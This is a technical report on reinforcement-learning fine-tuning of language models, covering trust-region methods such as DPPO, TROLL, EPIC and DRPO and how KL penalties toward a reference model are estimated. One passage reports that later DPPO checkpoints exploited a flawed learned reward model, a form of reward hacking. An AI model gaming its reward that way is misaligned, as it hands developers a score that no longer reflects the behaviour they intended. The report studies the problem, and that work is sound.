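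Top-K should be close to exact in practice. In one run, the 20 most likely tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. But Top-K performed no better than the binary version in the one setting where Qi and colleagues compared them. They describe its overhead as minimal, but *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its memory use was prohibitive and its threshold very hard to tune.

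### Training-inference mismatch

The choice of starting point for the measurement matters as much as the choice of divergence. Rounding errors and small differences in implementation cause the training-inference mismatch between the program that trains the model and the program that generates text. It tends to be worse in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a rounding difference can change the router's choice. It is also worse when developers save time by storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16.

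Many open-source systems recompute the sampled tokens' probabilities in the training program, using the parameters that generated the batch, and measure each update against those recomputed values. This measurement leaves out the mismatch between the generator and the training program. Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 0.30, the training program recomputes it as 0.40, and an update raises it to 0.44. The ratio of the new probability to the recomputed one is 1.1, which is inside the usual clipping interval, but its ratio to the probability that produced the sample is 1.47.

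Developers can reduce the mismatch directly by using higher precision or making the two programs match more closely. For mixture-of-experts models, they can also use routing replay, which records the router's choices during generation and reuses them in training. These fixes reduce speed, use more memory, or work only with particular software.

### Which updates make training collapse

Qi and colleagues studied stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 problems from the MATH dataset. The initial model could already solve each problem some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. For each batch of 64 problems, the model wrote eight responses per problem and the optimiser took four steps.

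Without a trust region, training collapsed even at a learning rate of about one millionth, as the gap between the two programs' probabilities kept growing. Capping the probability ratios at 3, a common way to reduce noise, made it collapse sooner. Training also collapsed with ratio clipping around the recomputed policy. DPPO, which measured divergence from the sampling policy, kept the gap small and reached almost perfect reward, but it collapsed when the team measured from the recomputed policy instead, with nothing else changed. Measuring from the sampling policy also removes the need for recomputation, which the team estimates cuts training costs by about 25%.

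The team then looked for the updates responsible for the collapse. Starting from the version with no trust region, they blocked only tokens with negative advantages whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5. This was enough to stabilise training. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose, and a threshold of 0.5 measured from the recomputed policy also failed. At most 0.5% of updates met the 0.5 threshold. Blocking them prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that they caused it, at least in this model. Qi and colleagues suggest that strongly penalising a token the model considers likely damages what it has learned.

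These results strongly support a trust region around the true sampling policy, but they give weaker support for replacing the ratio. If a token's probability falls by at least 0.5, its ratio is at most 0.5, so ordinary clipping with a lower limit of 0.8 would also drop its gradient. The team tested clipping around the sampling policy in the same setup and does not list it among the methods that collapsed.

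### Larger runs and preference rewards

The difference between DPPO and clipping appears in the larger runs. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters in five configurations, using about 13,000 mathematics problems, and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition. DPPO learned faster than clipping and reached higher final scores in all five configurations, and training with clipping collapsed in one. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO without routing replay outperformed clipping with routing replay.

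Other experiments used rewards from a learned reward model. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and ended higher. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge model to compare a model's responses with those of a baseline model. On this benchmark, a Qwen3 model's win rate, adjusted for response length, was 59.4% before training, 77.1% after GRPO and 80.9% after DPPO.

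Those scores come from step 150. By step 450 DPPO's reward had risen from 51 to 70, but its later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which the team attributes to reward hacking. Limiting each update does not prevent the policy from exploiting a flawed reward model over many updates, and a method that learns faster may do so sooner.

### Projecting each distribution back to the limit

*TROLL* enforces its per-token limit by a different mechanism. When the updated distribution $\pi$ at some position is too far from $\mu$, it computes the nearest distribution within the limit and uses that in the training objective:

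$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{p}\ \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \mu) \le \delta$$

The solution is a weighted geometric average of the two policies,

$$\hat{\pi}(a) \propto \mu(a)^{\eta/(1+\eta)}\, \pi(a)^{1/(1+\eta)}$$

where $\eta$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the constraint. It is zero when $\pi$ is already within the limit. Otherwise the algorithm searches for the value that makes the divergence exactly $\delta$. If "yes" and "no" start at 0.5 each, an update moves them to 0.8 and 0.2, and the limit is 0.05 nats, the projection returns "yes" to about 0.66.

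The projection is differentiable, so gradients pass through it. At a position with many possible tokens, training can keep shifting probability among them along the edge of the permitted region, whereas clipping would drop the sampled token's gradient. *TROLL* reports faster, more stable training and higher final success than clipping on mathematics and code. As Yao and colleagues point out, the projection requires solving an optimisation problem for every token. *TROLL* reduces the computation by working with only the most important tokens at each position. The projection constrains only the distribution in the training objective. The model generates its next batch without it, so that batch may come from a policy outside the permitted region.

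### Limiting the drift of a whole prefix

A limit on each token does not stop small changes from multiplying over a long response. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, limit the ratio for the whole prefix, meaning everything from the start of the response to the current token:

$$r_t^{\text{pre}} = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \rho_k$$

They show that weighting each exact advantage by this prefix ratio gives the change in expected reward with no approximation error. The usual objective weights the advantage by $\rho_t$ alone.

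EPIC starts from the requirement that the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over the first $t$ tokens be at most $t\delta$. This KL equals the average, over samples from $\mu$, of $\phi(r_t^{\text{pre}})$, where $\phi(r) = r - 1 - \log r$. To turn the requirement into clipping limits for a particular response, EPIC solves

$$\phi(r) = \frac{t\,\delta}{\bar{p}_t}$$

where $\bar{p}_t$ is the geometric mean of the sampled tokens' original probabilities. There is one solution below 1 and one above it. Li and colleagues use $\delta = 0.0005$ for the lower limit and 0.002 for the upper one. After 100 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.8, the prefix ratio may range from about 0.69 to 1.88.

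The final method still uses clipping and checks sampled prefixes one at a time, so it does not guarantee that the average KL stays within $t\delta$. It also takes the $t$-th root of each prefix ratio before using it as a weight, because the raw products cause spikes in the gradient, but this makes the originally exact formula approximate.

Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with eight updates per batch. Over three runs, EPIC averaged 39.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 28.7% for GRPO and 35.5% for DAPO. EPIC needs only a running sum of log-ratios that the training program already computes. In a separate comparison, it scored 38.1%, compared with 36.8% and 36.4% for two clipped methods with routing replay, and used 77.5% and 93.0% less non-GPU memory in the process that coordinates training.

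### Penalties that pull the policy back

A mask does nothing to bring a token back once it has gone too far. SPO (simple policy optimisation), which researchers first developed for simulated environments, replaces the mask with a quadratic penalty. Each token contributes

$$\rho_t \hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

With an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the slope of the objective with respect to the ratio is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, zero at 1.2 and −0.5 at 1.3. The incentive to increase the ratio therefore shrinks to zero at PPO's limit of 1.2 and reverses beyond it.

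Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) applied this penalty to language models in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, under the name CFPO. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics and reused each batch up to 16 times. Starting from base models, GRPO collapsed at eight reuses for the two smaller sizes and at 16 for the largest. CFPO broke down at 16 reuses for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, but not for the 3-billion-parameter model. The two methods performed about equally on three of four reasoning benchmarks. On the fourth, which consists of school mathematics problems, CFPO was worse at two of the three sizes, apparently because those models followed instructions less well.

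CFPO preserved other abilities better than RLOO, a clipped method, when each was used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a reward model learned from preferences. On a test of following precise instructions, the score fell from 59.6 to 55.6 with CFPO and to 47.0 with RLOO. CFPO requires changing one line of code, but it learns more slowly at first, so the model may have kept some of its ability simply because its policy had changed less.

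SPO and CFPO still use the ratio, so a rare token can produce an enormous penalty. Yao and colleagues found that tokens with probabilities of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of those sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model. Their June 2026 method, DRPO (divergence regularised policy optimisation), multiplies SPO's penalty by the token's original probability:

$$\rho_t \hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\delta}\,\mu(y_t \mid s_t)\,(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

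When an update moves a token's probability away from its value under the sampling policy, this method scales the token's gradient by $1 - |\pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \mu(y_t \mid s_t)|/\delta$. The scale reaches zero when the probability has changed by $\delta$, the same boundary as in DPPO's binary version, and becomes negative beyond it. For updates that bring the probability back, the minus sign becomes a plus, so the gradient grows.

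Adding a standard KL penalty toward the sampling policy works less well than DRPO. For one sampled token, the simplest estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$ is $-\log \rho_t$, which falls as the token becomes more likely. The penalty therefore keeps pushing up the probability of any rewarded token, and only averaging over many samples corrects this. DRPO outperformed this penalty in all six settings tested, which used models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. It also matched or beat every other method in each setting, including DPPO.

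The paper gives DRPO's threshold as 12.5, although a probability cannot change by more than 1. A threshold of 12.5 would keep the scale between 0.92 and 1.08, so the gradient would never reverse. If 12.5 is instead the coefficient $1/(2\delta)$, the threshold is 0.04, but the paper does not explain the number.

### Constraints, masks and penalties

| Method | What it limits | What happens beyond the limit | Type |
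|---|---|---|---|
| TROLL | KL at each token | The objective uses a distribution moved back to the limit | Constraint |
| DPPO | Estimated total variation or KL at each token | Gradients that push further disappear | Mask |
| EPIC | Probability ratio of the whole prefix | Gradients that push further disappear | Mask |
| SPO and CFPO | Probability ratio of the sampled token | The gradient reverses | Penalty |
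| DRPO | Change in the sampled token's probability | The gradient reverses | Penalty |

By this report's definition, only *TROLL* imposes an explicit constraint, and it constrains only the distribution in its objective. DPPO's $\delta$ is a divergence threshold, but the policy can overshoot it in the same ways it can overshoot PPO's clipping interval.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, measured how well the mask predicts what an update will do. DPPO measures distance from the distribution but still infers direction from the sampled token alone, and the two can conflict. Suppose the likeliest token has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, the sampled token from 0.10 to 0.12, and a third has fallen from 0.30 to 0.08. DPPO blocks a further rise in the sampled token, although most of the extra probability would come from the likeliest token and so bring the policy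 closer to where it started. For a sampled token $k$, Zhou and colleagues derive the rate at which raising it changes $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$:

$$\dot{D} = (\pi_k - \mu_k) + \sum_i \pi_i(\mu_i - \pi_i)$$

In this example the rate is −0.125, so the predictive mask keeps the gradient. The mask needs top-K probabilities because the two tests always agree under the binary KL approximation.

The correction rarely changes which tokens are masked. Across 61 batches of 1,024 responses, an average of 1,435 tokens per batch were beyond the threshold, and the two tests disagreed on about 82 of them. Divergence from the sampling policy then rose for 36.9% of the disputed tokens that DPPO's test kept and 34.2% of those that the predictive test kept. The predictive mask still improved accuracy over DPPO in all four of the team's training settings.

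### How strong is the evidence against clipping?

| Comparison | Models and tasks | Settings for clipping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Five large runs, 8 and 30 billion parameters, mathematics | Lower limit 0.2, upper limit 0.27 | DPPO ahead in all five |
| Cai and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, mathematics and code | Lower limit 0.2, upper limit 0.2 or about 0.25 | DPPO ahead on mathematics, level on code |
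| Li and colleagues | 30 billion parameters, mathematics | Published defaults | EPIC ahead by 3.9 points |
| Çağatan and colleagues | 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mathematics and preferences | Existing recipes | Similar reasoning scores, later collapse with CFPO |
| Yao and colleagues | 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, mathematics | Lower limit 0.2, upper limit 0.28 | DRPO equal or ahead in all six settings |

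In every row, the people who ran the clipping baseline were proposing a replacement for it. The papers on DPPO, DRPO and predictive masks share several authors, and so do the papers on EPIC and Generalized PPO, so the evidence comes from fewer groups than there are papers.

Cai and colleagues tested DPPO independently of its developers, although they too were promoting a rival method. They compared four divergences, each estimated in three ways, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On four mathematics benchmarks, DPPO averaged 39.0%, compared with 27.7% for GRPO's symmetric clipping and 34.6% for DAPO's asymmetric clipping. On four code benchmarks, DPPO scored 53.8%, slightly below DAPO's 54.3%.

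Most of DPPO's advantage over GRPO in mathematics disappears with a small change to clipping. In Cai's setup, the two clipped methods differed only in the upper limit, which was 1.2 for GRPO and about 1.25 for DAPO, yet their scores were 6.9 points apart. Either clipping is very sensitive to this limit or results vary a lot between runs. Either way, a comparison with one default setting is weak evidence of what well-tuned clipping could achieve.

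Qi and colleagues tested several upper limits in one setting, and DPPO beat them all. But they kept the lower limit at 0.2, even though another of their experiments suggested that the lower limit matters more for learning speed. Poor tuning can also hurt DPPO. Yao and colleagues found that DPPO worked best in 8-bit training with a threshold of 0.6, where it roughly matched DRPO, but they used 0.15 in their main comparison.

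Rankings also change between setups. RIPO, an earlier method by Cai and colleagues that gives rare tokens wider ratio limits, scored 5.9 points higher than DAPO in the Generalized PPO paper. In the EPIC paper, which used a larger model and a partly different set of benchmarks, it scored 2.5 points lower than DAPO. Even the need for a trust region varies. In Yao's experiments, training without one declined in three of six settings but sometimes performed as well as the constrained methods.

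Measured limits are most clearly better when the mismatch between programs is large. In both of Zhou's 8-bit settings with a 30-billion-parameter model, training with clipping collapsed, while DPPO and the predictive masks remained stable. Yao and colleagues also found that ratio-based methods, including SPO, often collapsed at low precision.

It is less clear that accurate measurement is the reason. Top-K captures more of the distribution than the binary approximation but did no better in Qi's test. The best method in Cai's comparison scored 41.5% on mathematics and 59.7% on code without measuring the whole distribution. It multiplies the sampled token's log-ratio by that token's original probability, which allows rare tokens much larger ratios than common ones.

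Qi and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with ordinary clipping but removed both limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. This change alone made learning substantially faster and kept training stable, without any measurement of divergence. Removing only the upper limit for those tokens kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy later collapsed and performance fell.

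## What does a KL penalty toward the reference model do?

A KL penalty trades off reward against closeness to the reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, at a rate set by the coefficient β. The penalty in the code often differs from the one in the stated objective. In GRPO, for example, the objective contains the reverse KL, but the usual code follows the gradient of the forward KL.

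### The optimal policy

For a prompt $x$, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

To find the policy that maximises it, multiply each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

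Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. When this replaces $r$ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only maximum, and the objective is lower for any other policy by exactly β times that policy's reverse KL from $\pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity and cites a 2022 paper by Korbak and colleagues for details. Training with the penalty therefore amounts to minimising the reverse KL to $\pi^*$, which combines the reference policy with the reward. Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference".

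### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, $e$ and $e^3$, or about 1, 2.7 and 20. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, which add up to 2.38. Dividing each product by that total gives the optimal policy's probabilities.

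| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |

A policy that always gave C would earn the full reward of 3, but its divergence would be $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.00 nats. At β = 1 its penalised score would be 0.004, compared with 0.40 for the untrained reference and 0.87 for the optimum.

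Halving β from 1 to 0.5 makes the divergence three and a half times as large. Doubling all the rewards and leaving β at 1 has the same effect, because the formula contains only the ratio $r/\beta$. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because the constant cancels when dividing by $Z$. The divergence that a given β produces therefore depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the reference policy distributes probability over them.

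The scale of the rewards can also change during training, because GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but doesn't divide the KL penalty in the loss. In the earlier example with two correct solutions out of eight, this multiplies the reward's weight by 2.3, which has the same effect on that update as dividing β by 2.3. Prompts with different success rates therefore have different effective penalties under the same β.

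β is easiest to interpret as an exchange rate, since each nat of divergence costs β units of reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a β of 0.001, one extra percentage point of correct answers is worth 10 nats.

### From whole responses to single tokens

A real model chooses one token at a time, and its possible responses are too numerous for anyone to compute $Z$. (DPO starts from the same formula and avoids $Z$ by comparing two responses to the same prompt.) The optimum still has a simple form at each position. If the reward comes only at the end, the optimal probability of a token $a$ after the text $s$ is

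$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid s, a\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid s\big]}$$

where both averages are over the ways in which the reference policy would finish the response. Suppose that the reference gives two next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and that it goes on to reach a correct answer half the time after one of them and a tenth of the time after the other. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 1, the optimum raises the better token to 0.61. As β approaches zero, it rises to 0.83, which is its share of the reference's correct responses.

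In *Advantage Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write the logarithm of this fraction as an advantage divided by β. Their "soft" advantage counts the KL penalty as part of the reward. They prove that a policy is optimal if and only if its log-ratio to the reference equals its own soft advantage divided by β for every token in every situation. They also derive the token-level shortfall from the optimum, which is again β times a reverse KL.

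### The optimum can concentrate on a few responses

Because the formula multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, a response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability at the optimum, however high its reward. Language models rarely reach this limit, since the softmax never returns exactly zero. With a small β, the multiplier can also outweigh almost any low reference probability. At β = 0.001, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's probability by $e^{1000}$ before renormalising. Sampling is the tighter limit in practice, because the model has to generate a response during training before that response can be rewarded.

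Many researchers have reported that reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied. The usual explanation is that reverse KL is "mode-seeking", meaning that a policy can have low reverse KL to a target with several peaks while covering only one of them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that the target itself usually has most of its probability in one place, so even a perfect optimiser would produce a model with little variety. In a summary of the paper, they describe the loss of diversity as "the natural consequence of correctly optimizing" the objective.

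The argument follows from the ratio of two responses at the optimum:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

A small β exaggerates differences in reward. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000. When the rewards are equal, as with two correct solutions to a mathematics problem, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays as it was in the reference. If the reference writes one solution 10% of the time and the other 0.1%, the first remains 100 times as common at every β. *SAGE* (2026) likewise argues that multiplying the reference probabilities in this way leads training to neglect rare but correct lines of reasoning.

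GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all the high-reward regions. They report that this improved diversity and performance in both language models and models that generate molecules. The change can be small. The two solutions above become equally common if the rarer one gets an extra reward of $\beta \ln 100$, which is 0.046 at β = 0.01. By the same arithmetic, an error of 0.046 in a learned reward model can make one response 100 times as common as another that is equally good.

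*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict GX-Chen's argument. It proves that the optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can still be negligible. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, response A keeps a probability of about one in 760 billion.

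Other papers still treat the direction of the KL as the cause. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing reverse KL with other divergences, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes a method that approximates forward KL. The three-response example partly supports both sides. If the penalty is β times the forward KL, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives C a probability of 96%, so it also concentrates, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue. But A keeps 2.3%, so a model would still produce it regularly. With equal rewards, switching to forward KL does not help, because both optima keep the reference's proportions among the correct responses.

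*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing the collapse. This is consistent with the formula, in which a larger β always keeps the optimum closer to the reference, so a weak penalty offers little protection.

The limits of the network can make the collapse worse. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to correct responses as β shrinks, which is as varied as the reference's own correct responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a qualitative prediction for a network that cannot represent this restricted policy. At a small β, almost any gain in correctness outweighs the added KL penalty, so training favours policies that the network can represent and that are nearly always correct,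 such as one that repeats a few safe answers.

A single β also treats easy and hard prompts alike. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show that rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts leads to the same optimum as ordinary training with a separate coefficient for each prompt:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}(x) = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1 - p^*(x))^{k-1}}$$

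Here $p^*(x)$ is the optimal policy's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. With $k = 4$, the coefficient is 250β for a problem that the optimal policy solves 90% of the time and about β/3 for one that it solves 10% of the time. The stronger penalty on easy problems stops the model from concentrating further on answers it already gives reliably. In tests on mathematics and code, Matrenok and colleagues' method matched one that trains directly on groups of attempts, while generating only a fraction as many responses.

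### Estimating the penalty

All of this assumes that training follows the gradient of the reverse KL. In practice the program works from an estimate, usually one of three formulas that John Schulman, the lead author of the TRPO and PPO papers, described in a blog post. For a token or response $y$ sampled from the current policy,

$$k_1 = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}, \qquad k_2 = \frac12 \left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1 - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

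$k_1$ is the log-ratio estimate described earlier, whose average is the reverse KL. $k_3$ is $k_1$ plus the term $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi - 1$, whose average is zero, so the average of $k_3$ is also the reverse KL. The extra term usually cancels some of the noise and keeps $k_3$ from being negative. $k_2$ has a different average, but it is close to the reverse KL when the two policies are similar.

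If the current policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and the reference gives them (0.9, 0.1), the true reverse KL is 0.511 nats. $k_1$ is −0.588 for the first token and 1.609 for the second, while $k_3$ is 0.212 and 0.809. Both estimators average 0.511, but the $k_3$ values are much closer together. $k_2$ averages 0.734.

The advantage of $k_3$ can disappear when the current policy is much narrower than the reference. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two bell curves, one a fifth as wide as the other, whose true divergence is 1.134 nats. Over four runs of 10,000 samples each, $k_1$ averaged between 1.12 and 1.14, while $k_3$ averaged between 0.66 and 0.98, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 26.7. In such cases, extremely rare samples contribute most of the true average of $k_3$, and a run usually misses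 them.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good gradient. The current policy affects the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways. It appears in the formula for $k$, and it determines which tokens the program samples. The gradient of the average therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[k(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla k(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[k(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

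PPO-based RLHF puts the penalty in the reward. It computes $k$ without differentiating it, subtracts β times $k$ from the reward, and applies the policy gradient, which produces only the second part of the penalty's gradient. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss and differentiates $k$ itself. This produces only the first part, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling step.

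For $k_1$, the first part is the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$. This is always zero, because the probabilities have to sum to 1 and a rise in one means a fall in others. The second part must then be the whole gradient of the reverse KL:

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

So $k_1$ works in the reward but only adds noise in the loss. Differentiating $k_2$ gives $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\, \nabla \log \pi$, the expression inside the average above, so $k_2$ is correct in the loss even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence.

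Differentiating $k_3$ gives $(1 - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)\, \nabla \log \pi$. The 1 contributes nothing on average. In the other term, the factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ converts an average over the current policy's samples into one over the reference's samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla k_3(y)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

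This is the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the effect "completely incidental" because it comes entirely from the term meant only to reduce noise.

The two-token example shows the difference in size. A network computes the probabilities from one number per token, called a logit, and here they depend only on the first token's logit minus the second's. The table gives the expected gradient of each penalty with respect to this difference. A negative value means that reducing the penalty makes the first token more likely, which here brings the policy closer to the reference.

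| Estimator and place | Expected gradient on fresh samples | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Reverse KL | −0.549 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | Reverse KL | −0.549 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | 0 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Forward KL | −0.400 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.149 |

Using $k_3$ in the reward is worse than the table suggests, because it can push the policy away from the reference. If the reference is still (0.9, 0.1) and the policy has moved to (0.99, 0.01), the second token is too rare, and a correct penalty would make it more common. But $k_3$ is positive whenever the probabilities differ, in either direction, and it is 0.004 for the first token and 6.7 for the second. Subtracting it therefore lowers the reward for the second token far more than for the first, which makes the second token even rarer.

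### How the forward-KL version behaves

When the policy is close to the reference, the forward and reverse versions hardly differ. Each multiplies $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ by a coefficient, which is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for reverse KL and $1 - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ for $k_3$ in the loss. For a token that is 10% more likely than in the reference, these are 0.095 and 0.091. For one that is 100 times as likely, they are 4.6 and 0.99, so $k_3$ discourages it much less. For one that is 100 times less likely, they are −4.6 and −99. The model seldom samples such a token, but under $k_3$ a single sample can dominate the update. Liu and colleagues consider both effects weaknesses of $k_3$ in the loss. They point to an alternative penalty from MiniMax-01, an open model, with the coefficient $\pi - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which stays between −1 and 1.

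The two versions also lead to different optimal policies. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\lambda - r(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example at β = 1, this gives 0.23, 0.12 and 0.65, compared with 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42 for reverse KL. The reverse KL from the reference is then 1.33 nats, nearly twice the intended 0.68. At β = 0.5 the order changes, with 2.01 nats for the forward version and 2.37 for the reverse. Neither version is consistently stricter, so a value of β that worked with one may not suit the other.

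Most programs compute the penalty separately for each token of a response. If the penalty is in the loss, it then ignores how each token affects those that follow. Suppose that the first token has two options, and that the policy and the reference give them the same probabilities but differ greatly in what they predict after one of them. The gradient of the full KL would make that option less likely. A per-token loss does not discourage that option, because the probabilities match at the first position. Tang and Munos show that even $k_2$ in the loss gives only part of the sequence-level gradient when applied per token. $k_1$ in the reward gives all of it, provided that each token's update includes the penalties on later tokens.

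### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a problem with 100 possible responses, where they could compute the exact answer. The policies trained with correct gradients approached the reverse-KL optimum, and came closer to it when each gradient used more samples. The policy trained with $k_3$ in the loss settled at the forward-KL optimum instead. In a separate test with no reward, the policy trained with $k_1$ in the loss moved further from the reference.

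Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. For a given reward, the model diverged most from its reference with $k_1$ in the loss. $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient gave nearly the same trade-off between reward and divergence, probably because the model stayed close enough to its reference for the two directions of KL to agree. The two methods differed clearly when the policies started far apart, in an experiment that trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. The correct per-token gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while $k_3$ in the loss reduced it only a little. Gradients for the whole sequence reduced it faster than the per-token gradient.

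Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 7,300 problems with β = 0.5, using fresh samples for every update. The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks and on general reasoning benchmarks.

| Penalty | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
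| $k_1$ in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As expected from the derivation, the models with $k_1$ in the loss trained much like those with no penalty. Late in training, the larger one drifted further from the reference than the unpenalised model. $k_2$ kept the policy closer to the reference than $k_3$ and gave steadier training, but its scores were slightly lower. Both $k_2$ and $k_3$ lowered scores by many points, which suggests that β = 0.5 was far too strong for these tasks.

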